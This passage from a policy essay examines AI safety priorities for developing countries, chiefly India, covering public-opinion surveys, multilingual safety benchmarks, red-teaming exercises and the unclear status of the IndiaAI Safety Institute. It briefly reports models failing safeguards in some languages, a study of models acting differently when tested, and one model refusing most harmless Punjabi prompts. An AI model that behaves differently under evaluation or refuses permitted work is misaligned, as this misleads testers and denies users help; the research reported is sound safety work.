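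*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) provides the best comparison. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed nationally representative samples in 25 countries, with 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 Americans. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the three answers.

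| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 9% |
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 10% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Indians were much less worried than Americans but not especially enthusiastic. Only 16% were mainly excited, about the same as in Germany, and about a quarter gave no answer. Fewer than half of the adults in India and Kenya had heard or read even a little about AI. Their low concern may come in large part from unfamiliarity, so it is weak evidence that they have considered the risks and found them small. National income explains only part of the pattern, since Brazilians worried almost as much as Americans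 and South Koreans worried least of all.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2026, Public First, a British research firm, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that Brazil was among the most optimistic countries, after Nigeria, Vietnam and India. A Brazilian can expect AI to help society as a whole and still feel uneasy about encountering more of it in daily life.

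Several other surveys find more optimism in poorer regions:

- A UN Development Programme survey of 21 countries found that more than six in ten people in developing countries had faith that AI serves the best interests of society, according to The Star's *Study* (2025).
- In its yearly AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) asked whether products and services that use AI made people excited or nervous. In Latin America 56% were excited and 47% nervous. In North America the figures were 29% and 65%.
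- A survey of 61,316 people in 32 countries for the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, found people in the Global South, and especially Africa, far more positive than those in the North, according to TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa*.

Online surveys are less reliable in poorer countries, where more people are offline. Ipsos (2026), in a poll for Google, interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries, including India. An online sample can represent Canadians reasonably well because nearly all of them use the internet. In India, even a larger online sample would leave out roughly a third of the population, and those people are more likely to be poor, old or rural. Leaving them out probably makes Indians look more optimistic about AI than they are, since Poushter and colleagues found that near-constant internet users tend to be more excited about AI and that people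 with less education are generally more concerned. Pew found smaller gaps between rich and poor countries, and its results deserve more trust because it interviewed people face to face in India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Brazil.

Stanford HAI's *Public opinion* (2026) reports that nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country surveyed, while excitement rose by two points.

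These results do not show that people in developing countries would choose protection from bias over protection from dangerous models, because respondents were not asked to choose between them. Many of Public First's respondents feared AI taking control, as well as job losses and criminal misuse. People apparently have both kinds of worry, although policy documents treat them separately.

### Safety as a way to adopt AI

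High public trust also complicates the argument that safety work helps poorer countries adopt AI. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Brookings Institution, 2025) that people use a new technology when they believe it will work without harming them, and that investors prefer countries with clear and stable rules. If they are right, spending on safety would bring the benefits of AI sooner, and a finance ministry would not have to choose between safety and those benefits.

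Wiaterek and colleagues' main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by phone. They attribute its rapid growth partly to strong security and the institutions behind it, which reassured customers. They also cite the Philippines' nuclear plant at Bataan, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a warning against importing technology without attending to local risks.

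M-PESA is a less straightforward example than Wiaterek and colleagues suggest. Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007 without a special law and issued detailed rules only in 2014. But the bank required some protections from the start, such as keeping customers' money in a trust, so this history supports a few well-chosen safeguards over either a full rulebook or none. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in the global majority. If so, safety measures are needed less to win trust than to keep it after something goes wrong. For example, a farmer who loses a crop to a chatbot's bad advice may ignore a better chatbot later.

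The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) turned the argument into proposals for the New Delhi summit, drawing on a workshop with experts from North and South. It suggested that India lead a shared public infrastructure for AI, with data sets, models and computing that other countries could adapt for health, farming and schools. The infrastructure would include safety and consent standards from the start. The paper also proposed that the global majority lead a review of what happens after governments and companies put AI to use. The review would record benefits as well as harms such as biometric surveillance and exploitative data labelling, which researchers rarely document in poorer countries.

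That review would be useful to both sides, because supporters currently rely on comparisons with phones and nuclear power. Better evidence would come from AI projects, such as a comparison of clinics that tested a diagnostic tool before using it with clinics that didn't. The argument that safety helps adoption is also much stronger for tests of products that people will use than for research on loss of control. A hospital can see the benefit of product testing within months. Preventing a catastrophe benefits every country, including those that contributed nothing, so each government has a reason to let others fund the work.

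### Weak defences and a payment system

Poorer countries may nevertheless have the most to lose from some frontier risks. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that states with fewer resources are less able to absorb a large shock. In 2022 a ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica led to a national emergency and, by their account, cost the country about 2.4% of its annual output. The attackers didn't need an advanced AI model, but if models let less skilled criminals do the same, countries with old software and few security staff will be the easiest targets.

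Segun and colleagues describe similar weaknesses in Africa. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, although such counts include many failed attempts. AI programming tools can find flaws in poorly protected government websites, and fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money. Segun and colleagues also worry that armed groups such as Boko Haram could use freely available models to spread propaganda and hide their identities.

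The most exposed countries are those that have moved essential services online faster than they have learned to protect them. A district that keeps its records on paper may have weak defences, but it has little for a hacker to attack. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low adoption limits some of the harm from faulty AI systems, but attackers can still use AI against people who have never used it.

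India's UPI is such a service, and around 500 million people use it to pay shops and each other directly from their bank accounts. In July 2024 ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which supplies software to small Indian banks. UPI's operator cut C-Edge off from the payment network to protect everyone else. Customers of about 300 small banks, many of them rural cooperatives, temporarily lost access to payments, while larger banks kept running.

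Suppose that next time an attacker uses a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in a supplier's software, then breaks into hundreds of banks at once. The operator disconnects them, and the remaining banks set their fraud-detection systems to block anything unusual. Some of those systems were trained mainly on data from salaried city customers, so they freeze the accounts of farmers who have just sold a harvest. Meanwhile, fraudsters phone worried customers with cloned voices in Bhojpuri or Odia and offer to restore their accounts.

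A frontier tester could have reduced the damage by measuring before release how well the model finds such flaws, and by making sure Indian banks heard about the danger in time to fix their software. A human-centric tester would have checked whether the fraud systems wrongly froze rural accounts more often, whether warnings existed in the customers' languages, and how quickly someone without a smartphone could get an account reopened. Either tester alone would have left serious harm in place. The attack also counts as a safety risk under Aggarwal and colleagues' test, since better safeguards in the attacker's model might have prevented it.

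They also warn about payment systems that depend on foreign AI services. If a bank's fraud detection ran on an American model and the US government cut off foreign users, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, the bank could lose its defence during an attack. A government that cares about sovereignty therefore has a practical reason to study frontier models and prepare a substitute.

### Open models and slower development

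The two agendas conflict most clearly over open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Many developing countries want more of them. A university can adapt one to its own languages, a clinic can run it without sending patients' records abroad, and no foreign government can switch it off. The Oxford proposals asked governments at the New Delhi summit to commit to open-weight models, and praised N-ATLAS, a multilingual Nigerian model.

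The same features are a problem for someone worried about severe misuse. A user can train an open model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If a model could give an untrained person serious help with making a pathogen, publishing it would put every country at risk, including those with few hospitals. But keeping it closed would deny researchers in Accra or Dhaka a tool they could have used freely.

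A capability threshold would remove much of the conflict, because developers could publish models that test below it for dangerous capabilities and hold back the rest. Vaishnaw endorses both "responsible openness" and capability thresholds in his foreword, and the Oxford proposals include safeguards against the spread of dangerous models. Most models for farming advice or primary schools would probably fall well below any reasonable threshold.

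The hard cases are models whose useful abilities are also the dangerous ones. A Kenyan bank might want to check its own software with the model that is best at finding flaws, but an attacker would choose the same model. Restricting the model might protect the bank from criminals, but the bank would then need permission to use it from the developer, and perhaps from the developer's government. Pakistan's foreign minister had this kind of gatekeeping in mind at the UN. Restrictions would be easier to accept if vetted hospitals, banks and security teams in poorer countries were guaranteed access, and those countries helped set the threshold for restricting a model.

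Slowing the development of frontier models raises a similar difficulty. A clinic in Malawi with no specialist might gain more from a better diagnostic model than a hospital in Boston would, so a six-month delay could harm its patients more, if the clinic could afford the model at all. But the delay would also give Malawi's banks and ministries six months to replace old software, and they probably need that time more than their counterparts in Boston do.

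## What a developing country can add to safety testing

Checking whether a bank's fraud system treats Bhojpuri speakers fairly takes skilled people, and so does checking whether a frontier model could break into the bank. No safety institute has enough skilled people to do everything, but two institutes could divide the work according to comparative advantage.

In a hypothetical example, Country A's institute can do 50 tests a year, in any mix of frontier tests and tests in local languages. Country B's institute can do five frontier tests a year, and can replace each one with five language tests, up to a total of 25. A can do more of either kind. But A gives up one frontier test for each language test it does, while B gives up only a fifth of one, so B has the comparative advantage in language tests.

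| | Frontier tests | Language tests |
|---|---|---|
| A splits its effort evenly | 25 | 25 |
| B splits its effort evenly | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| **Total** | **27.5** | **37.5** |
| A does more frontier work | 30 | 20 |
| B does only language tests | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | **30** | **45** |

The same staff now produce 2.5 more frontier tests and 7.5 more language tests. Both countries gain if they exchange results on suitable terms. Suppose A gives B the results of 2.5 frontier tests, as many as B used to do for itself. If B gives the results of five language tests in return, A has 27.5 frontier and 25 language results, and B has 2.5 and 20. If B has to give ten, A has 27.5 and 30, and B has 2.5 and 15. In both cases each country does better than under the even split, but A gets most of the gain in the second.

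We cannot tell from the theory which of these bargains A and B will reach, or who will choose the tests. The theory also assumes that a language test is equally good whoever does it. If B's testers notice failures that A's would miss, B's contribution is worth more than the table suggests. But if A can hire B's testers directly, B's government may get nothing for their work.

Whether any real country resembles B depends on what its people and institutions can supply. Supporters of a larger role for developing countries usually cite these countries' languages, knowledge of local harms, large digital public infrastructure and cheaper skilled labour.

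### Languages and dialects

Recent tests have found that many AI models behave less safely in some languages than in others, so safety institutes need native speakers. Native speakers can write test questions that sound natural and recognise a harmful answer that a foreigner would miss. They can also check the work of an AI judge, a model that marks other models' answers.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test that the international network of safety institutes ran in early 2025, led by Singapore's institute. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages that included English, Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An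 AI judge marked the replies, and then people who knew each language marked them too.

The human markers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. The models did worst at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable reply only about half the time. But English did worse than the other languages on privacy, and Japanese and Korean are the languages of rich countries, so the results don't divide neatly between North and South. Most of the results also come from a single run with few markers per language.

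The AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The most common disagreement was when the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

In July 2025 the network tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 simulated tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The two agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to operate its tools. The agents scored slightly higher in English overall, but the order of the languages changed with the model and the type of task. The errors of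 the two AI judges that assessed the agents varied more consistently by language. The judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on them would get its least reliable results in these languages, which are spoken in India and East Africa.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers South Asian languages in more detail. Native speakers translated 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health into 12 languages. Ten models produced 60,000 replies, which GPT-4o labelled safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. It labelled 18.7% of the replies unsafe overall, but the rate ranged from about 1% for Grok-3 to nearly 50% for an older Qwen model. Replies in Hindi and Marathi were safe more often than those in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Models could also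 be too cautious. One from Mistral refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

*IndicSafe* found that a model's replies to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This sounds worse than it is, because a model with an independent 85% chance of getting the expected label in each language would get matching labels in all 12 for only about 14% of prompts. Some of the variation also comes from GPT-4o's labelling mistakes. Its agreement with human markers was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The differences between languages are real, but a government should look at the unsafe and refusal rates for each language before deciding where to send its testers.

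*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in ten African languages, including Amharic and Zulu, with about 1,000 prompts in each, half harmful and half harmless. The table shows how well some of the models handled safety in these languages and in English translations of the same prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
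| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, may have favoured the top-scoring model, which is also from OpenAI. Even so, the gap clearly almost disappears in the strongest commercial model and is very large in small models that anyone can download. Language testing may therefore become less valuable to the leading companies while remaining essential to a clinic in Malawi that runs a small model on its own computer.

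Azime and colleagues also found that weak models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers made no sense. A tester who counted these answers as refusals would overestimate the models' safety, and the danger would appear once the models' grammar improved. Native speakers can tell a refusal from nonsense. They can also help to fix the problem. Azime and colleagues used the data to train small filters for harmful prompts that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

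Testing models in more languages also matters for frontier safety. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks. It reports emerging evidence that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. A model that refuses dangerous help in English but gives it in another language puts people everywhere at risk, and the company that built it has its own reason to want that language tested.

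Dialects make safety testing harder to centralise. At the New Delhi summit Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that the Kiswahili spoken in Nairobi differs greatly from the Kiswahili spoken in Mombasa. A model could do well in textbook Kiswahili and still misunderstand many of the Kenyans who use it. Chair added that Masakhane works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages.

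But rich countries have large immigrant communities, so they can find speakers of most major languages without going through another government. Canada's institute analysed the Cantonese and Farsi results in the joint test. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri work for Oracle in the United States, and *AfriGuard* has several contributors at universities in Germany, Britain and America.

### Knowledge of local harms

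A fluent speaker may still not know what goes wrong in a particular place. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi at the same summit session. A pregnant woman whose waters have broken may say so in her own language with words that literally mean "I have thrown away water". An advice service that misses the meaning will not send her to a hospital. A safety institute would need people like Sibande to think of testing for this.

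Canada's Cantonese test shows that location matters even when the tester is fluent. The translators wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but the markers judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. Prompts about inheritance, abortion or insulting a public official would raise similar problems, with more at stake.

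The best example of organised local knowledge comes from Singapore. In late 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming exercise, in which outsiders deliberately tried to make AI models misbehave. According to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), the exercise brought together 54 experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries, including India, China, Indonesia and Vietnam. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* records that more than 300 people from seven countries also took part online. Participants looked for cultural stereotypes in the everyday output of four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION.

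Before the event, participants from each country helped choose that country's three most important kinds of bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes these as the basis of a shared taxonomy. This let each country's experts define the harm before anyone measured it. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that participants got models to produce biased output more often in regional languages than in English. This comparison is only suggestive, because the number of successes also depends on how often and how hard people tried in each language.

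A second round in 2026 was about apps that leak personal data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, with observers from ASEAN and the safety-institute network. Singapore, a small, rich city-state, has thus become the place where much of Asia pools its knowledge of AI harms. India sent experts to the first round, but Singapore set the theme and developed the method.

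Kenya has contributed test tasks as well as experts. Its institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the network's test of AI agents, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would need to attempt them. These were a small share of the test's 156 tasks, and they cannot show how common such fraud is in Kenya. But because of them, nine governments and offices jointly tested agents on a Kenyan concern, in all nine of the test's languages.

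*AfriGuard* is a more mixed case. Azime and colleagues consulted two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa when they drew up their ten categories of harm, and even the best models were poor at sorting prompts into them. But an American model, Grok 3, wrote the scenarios and prompts, which native speakers then checked for realism and authenticity. This is a quick way to produce thousands of questions, but reviewers may never be asked about harms the model left out. It could easily omit details such as the ASTRA researchers' point about Indians who hide their caste by using initials.

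### Has India produced a safety benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and marking rules for comparing models. Mayank Vatsa, a senior professor at IIT Jodhpur who works on AI, said in New Delhi in October 2026 that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Vatsa added that the models do not use benchmarks developed independently in India, according to Business Standard.

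Indian institutions have already produced material that can be used in safety testing. In 2024 researchers at IIT Bombay and Adobe published IndiBias, which tests language models for Indian stereotypes about caste, religion, region and other subjects. It is a safety benchmark if bias counts as a safety problem, as it does for India's government. AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, has released a collection of harmful prompts in Indian languages, mainly to help developers train models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used 199 of these prompts, in English and five Indian languages, to study whether models act differently when they are being tested.

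Two other recent works are weaker evidence against Vatsa. *IndicSafe* is a safety benchmark about Indian society, but its authors work for an American company. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a data set and a filter that blocks unsafe content in Indian languages. The filter also works to some extent in languages absent from its training data, including Dogri and Konkani. It is useful for protecting users, but a government that wants to compare ten companies' models needs a common test.

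Vatsa's complaint about use is harder to answer. The safety-institute network took the questions for its multilingual test from Meta, Japan's National Institute of Informatics, and MLCommons, an industry consortium based in America. The Japanese questions began as a national project, and the members translated them into languages as distant as Kiswahili and Telugu. For its test of agents, the network combined published benchmarks with Kenya's new tasks. Neither test used an Indian benchmark, although the first covered one Indian language and the second covered two. Japan and Kenya were represented when the members chose the questions, but India was not.

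Having nobody whose job is to get research adopted is therefore a bigger problem for India than a lack of researchers. Somebody also has to maintain a good benchmark by keeping part of it secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers, replacing questions that have become too easy, and rerunning it when a new model appears. Universities rarely get grants for this work, but a public institute could do it.

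### Systems that reach hundreds of millions

India's digital public infrastructure could show how an AI system performs when very large numbers of people use it, conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Suppose a voice assistant for payments mishears the amount in one of every 10,000 payments (an invented figure). In a trial of 1,000 payments, testers would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one error. Ten million payments would produce about 1,000 errors, enough to find out whether the assistant fails more often for women, older people or speakers of Odia.

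AI already runs on these systems. *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI*, an opinion piece by Sahasranamam for the World Economic Forum, lists voice payments through UPI, AI that helps match people's digital identities, and speech and translation tools that let doctors and nurses write electronic records. These examples show that India has somewhere to test AI safety, but they do not include any measurement of harm.

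Official figures have the same gap. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports a speech in which the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said that tools such as the government's Sanchar Saathi service had helped to disconnect more than 71 million fraudulent mobile connections. The article gives no error rate, but even a 1% rate would mean more than 700,000 wrongful disconnections. A human-centric tester would want to know how many honest customers were cut off and how long they waited to be reconnected.

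A system's scale helps testers only if officials record complaints, check a random sample of decisions and publish what they find. Scale alone did not expose the errors in Telangana's ration system. India has begun some of this work. According to Scindia, the country's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has developed national standards for AI fairness, robustness and incident reporting. If agencies followed one standard for reporting incidents, researchers could compare a payment system's errors with those of a health service.

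Payment and identity records are also very sensitive, so a safety institute that collected them could end up creating the surveillance it was supposed to examine. It would be safer for the operator to run an agreed test, release only totals, and let outsiders audit the procedure. The operator of Brazil's payment system, Pix, could then run the same test without either country seeing the other's records. If the same error appeared in both countries, a company would find it much harder to dismiss as a local problem.

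This may be the hardest of the claimed advantages for a rich institute to copy, because the institute cannot acquire a national payment system. This advantage also has the least evidence so far from actual safety tests.

### Cheaper skilled work

Safety testing takes a lot of routine labour. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said at the New Delhi summit that developers need to repeat evaluations as systems change, and that Microsoft would like to do careful, community-led work for thousands of languages. Even if AI does much of the translation and marking, people have to check the results and repair the testing software. A country with many engineers and moderate wages looks well placed to do this work.

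Scindia said in the October speech that India ranks first in the world for relative AI skill penetration, a measure of how common AI skills are among its workers, and that its developers contribute about 5.2% of the open-source AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars. He also said the IndiaAI Mission obtained its processors at roughly a third of the average world cost. These figures suggest that India has skilled people and fairly cheap compute. They do not show what a reliable safety test costs in India compared with Britain or Singapore, and any savings could be lost if a test had to be repeated.

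Low wages also differ from comparative advantage, which depends on what other work a country gives up. An Indian security researcher who can test a frontier model for hacking skills could instead protect Indian banks or earn a high salary from a foreign company. If India has only a few hundred such people, it gives up a good deal of other work for each one it assigns to frontier testing. It has many more native speakers who can judge whether an answer in Telugu is harmful, so it gives up less by using them. Country B in the invented example is in the same position.

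Some African projects show that useful testing can be done with little money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined 12 African projects. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processor time to study how much recorded speech a recognition system needs in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A South African team that tested sentiment analysis in local languages had no outside funding and used university hardware with some rented computing. It relied on volunteers to label the data, which limited how far it could expand. Neither team tested for severe dangers, which would have cost far more.

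An institute that judges AI by its effects on people also has to consider its markers, who read threats, hate speech and descriptions of abuse. Chair reminded the summit session of underpaid content moderators in Kenya. The *AfriGuard* team paid its markers more than the average daily wage in their countries and gave them safety training, optional breaks and extra time. These conditions make testing somewhat more expensive, but a country that left them out to compete on price would find it hard to argue credibly for human-centric safety.

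### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Researchers from several developing countries have begun to pool these advantages. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a responsible-AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab argued that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that independent organisations can meanwhile find problems that laboratory tests miss.

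At the launch, which Digital Watch transcribed, Aneja announced five projects for the coming year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages;
- a taxonomy of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents;
- work on public procurement, so that test results affect what governments buy;
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs;
- tests of whether AI tools serve doctors and other health workers well.

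This is a plan of work, so its launch shows only that there is interest. The procurement project could matter most because it would give companies a reason to care about the other four. Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, said at the session that, for now, "there is no penalty of not being safe."

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, welcomed the network as "timely but also late". He wanted regional centres, a yearly red-teaming exercise and a safety report from the Global South. He said testers there lack training in red-teaming, compute, tests that fit their languages and cultures, and a say in which risks the benchmarks measure. He added that many of his colleagues can examine models only from the outside, while people discussing evaluation usually assume that testers have access.

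India's government promised to support the network through the IndiaAI Mission. Abhishek Singh, who headed the mission at the time, hoped the network would serve the entire Global South. Government money could keep a benchmark running for years, but it might also make the network's members reluctant to test an Indian welfare system. The network's founders in Brazil and partners in Africa provide some protection against this, if they can publish results that the Indian government dislikes.

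Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre at IIT Madras, was worried that several such networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN. He urged them to coordinate and concentrate on problems that take more than one country to solve. Otherwise, small research groups could spend their time at launch events instead of doing research.

### Buying expertise without sharing decisions

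Richer institutes and companies can get most of this expertise without giving developing countries any authority. They can pay translators, invite experts for a week, fund a university team or use published data. In the worked example, countries A and B bargain with each other, but A may be able to deal with B's citizens one at a time.

Adan and colleagues give examples from medicine. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria contributed ultrasound scans to a study led from Barcelona, which tested how well AI models worked on them. Ten co-authors at African institutions received credit for collecting the images, but none for designing the study or analysing the results. The computing ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware does not explain why the African partners were left out of this work. An American study tested medical AI on its knowledge of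 herbal remedies from ten African countries. None of the researchers belonged to an African institution, and they took their information about the remedies from published sources.

The safety-institute network treats its members better than that, but it also divides the work unequally. Adan and colleagues coded every member's role in the network's three published joint tests, distinguishing authority over design, such as choosing harms and scoring rules, from control of infrastructure, such as compute and access to models. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the multilingual test, Kenya marked the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them. In the later test of agents, it contributed new tasks, but Singapore ran them on its own platform with its own scoring system. Kenyan staff are listed as co-authors of both reports.

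Some of this has an innocent explanation. It is efficient for one institute to run all the tests in the same way, and poverty cannot be the whole reason because Canada has no documented model runs either. Adan and colleagues, some of whom work at a centre that promotes wider access to AI, acknowledge that the public reports do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

India's position was weaker than Kenya's. The network had no Indian member institution, yet it tested models in Hindi and Telugu, which several hundred million Indians speak. This is awkward for India's negotiators because it shows that the network could run the tests without India. The AI judges were especially unreliable in both languages. An Indian institute might have caught the errors sooner, though Kenya's participation did not prevent similar problems in Kiswahili.

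Refusing to help would not get India very far. A company that needs Hindi speakers can find them in London or Texas, and if it can't be bothered, the people who suffer from the untested model will be Indians. Expertise brings influence when others cannot easily buy it elsewhere, or when it comes with rights that the experts obtain in advance. Four such rights would matter most:

- **Access before release.** None of the 12 African projects documents access to a commercial model before its launch, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to release it. Testers need the model early enough for the developer to fix what they find.
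- **Control of a whole test.** Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint exercise should lead at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring. Kenya would then decide what counts as a failure in a test of mobile-money fraud.
- **The means to repeat it.** A tester needs direct access to models and compute for several years, because a result may be out of date after the next update. Of the 12 African projects, only two controlled both the design and the infrastructure, and only those two reached what Adan and colleagues class as high independence. The link is partly a matter of definition, since they count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence.
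- **Freedom to publish.** If the developer or the lead institute can hold back an embarrassing result, other governments cannot use it.

Early access is the most valuable of these and the hardest to get. A developer may fear that an unreleased model will leak, and the American order of June 2026 showed that a government can shut out foreign users overnight. Testers could work through a secure connection or at a partner institute that already has the model. Either arrangement would reduce the risk of a leak, but the testers would still need somebody else's permission. A country that had spent years training them could lose access just when a dangerous model was about to be released.

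Government purchasing could give developers a reason to grant it anyway. If ministries in India, Kenya and Brazil agreed to buy only models that had passed a shared test in their own languages, companies would want to know the result before launch and would have to deal with whoever ran the test. In the invented example, country B could then ask for a vote on what the tests measure as well as copies of A's results, because A could not gain the buying power of B's ministries by hiring B's translators.

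## Whether India has built the safety institute the argument relies on

If Indian ministries agreed to buy only AI models that had passed a shared test, an Indian body would have to help write the test and run it. The government announced such a body, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, in January 2025. Since then, officials have described it both as established and as not yet set up.

### From consultation to guidelines

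The electronics and IT ministry, MeitY, consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute in October 2024. That December, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of India's upper house, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members. MeitY's four-page written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answers neither question. It lists 27 planned data laboratories by town and mentions the consultation at the end.

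The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the safety institute on 30 January 2025. The official release, MeitY's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), is mostly about cheap processors for Indian developers and doesn't mention the institute in its headline or summary. The IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute on a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities and companies join a central hub and take up research projects. They would work with Indian data and design tools for India's languages and social conditions. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), published the next day, repeated the plan but gave no opening date.

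The fullest description of the institute's job came in November 2025, in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A committee under Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras drafted them for MeitY. The committee called the institute "recently established" and wanted it to:

- test AI systems and develop draft standards, measures and testing methods;
- advise the government and companies, while sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank enforced the law;
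- study AI's effects on privacy, work, competition and online safety;
- train people in AI safety;
- represent India in the international network of safety institutes;
- help develop tools for law enforcement.

The committee also said that the institute should have a dedicated secretariat and adequate resources, which suggests that the institute lacked them.

### Conflicting accounts of its status

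Later descriptions of the institute are hard to reconcile. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote in autumn 2025 that it had launched in March 2024, but that is when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, seven months before the ministry consulted anyone about an institute. In a foreword to the guidelines, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, wrote that the Mission "has instituted" it. But in February 2026 a government explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), listed the institute among new bodies that the guidelines recommended establishing. A month later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work.

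It was still unclear in the autumn whether the government had established the institute. On 23 September Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that it had. Two weeks later, according to Business Standard, Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission said the mission would add safety projects after the institute's "formal constitution".

These accounts are compatible if the institute is so far a name for a research programme. Officials could call it established because the minister had announced it, and active because universities were working on projects under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar. Shrivastava was well placed to know that the formal step had not yet been taken.

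None of these official accounts cites a law, order or registration that created the institute. In India, parliament can create a public body by statute, the government can register a society or a non-profit company, or a ministry can issue an order. The choice does not by itself determine whether a body functions. Britain's institute operates without a separate legal existence because its ministry can sign agreements for it. Parliament provided for India's Data Protection Board by statute in 2023, but the ministry spent none of the ₹2 crore set aside for it in 2024–25, according to parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which oversees MeitY.

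### Staff, premises and money

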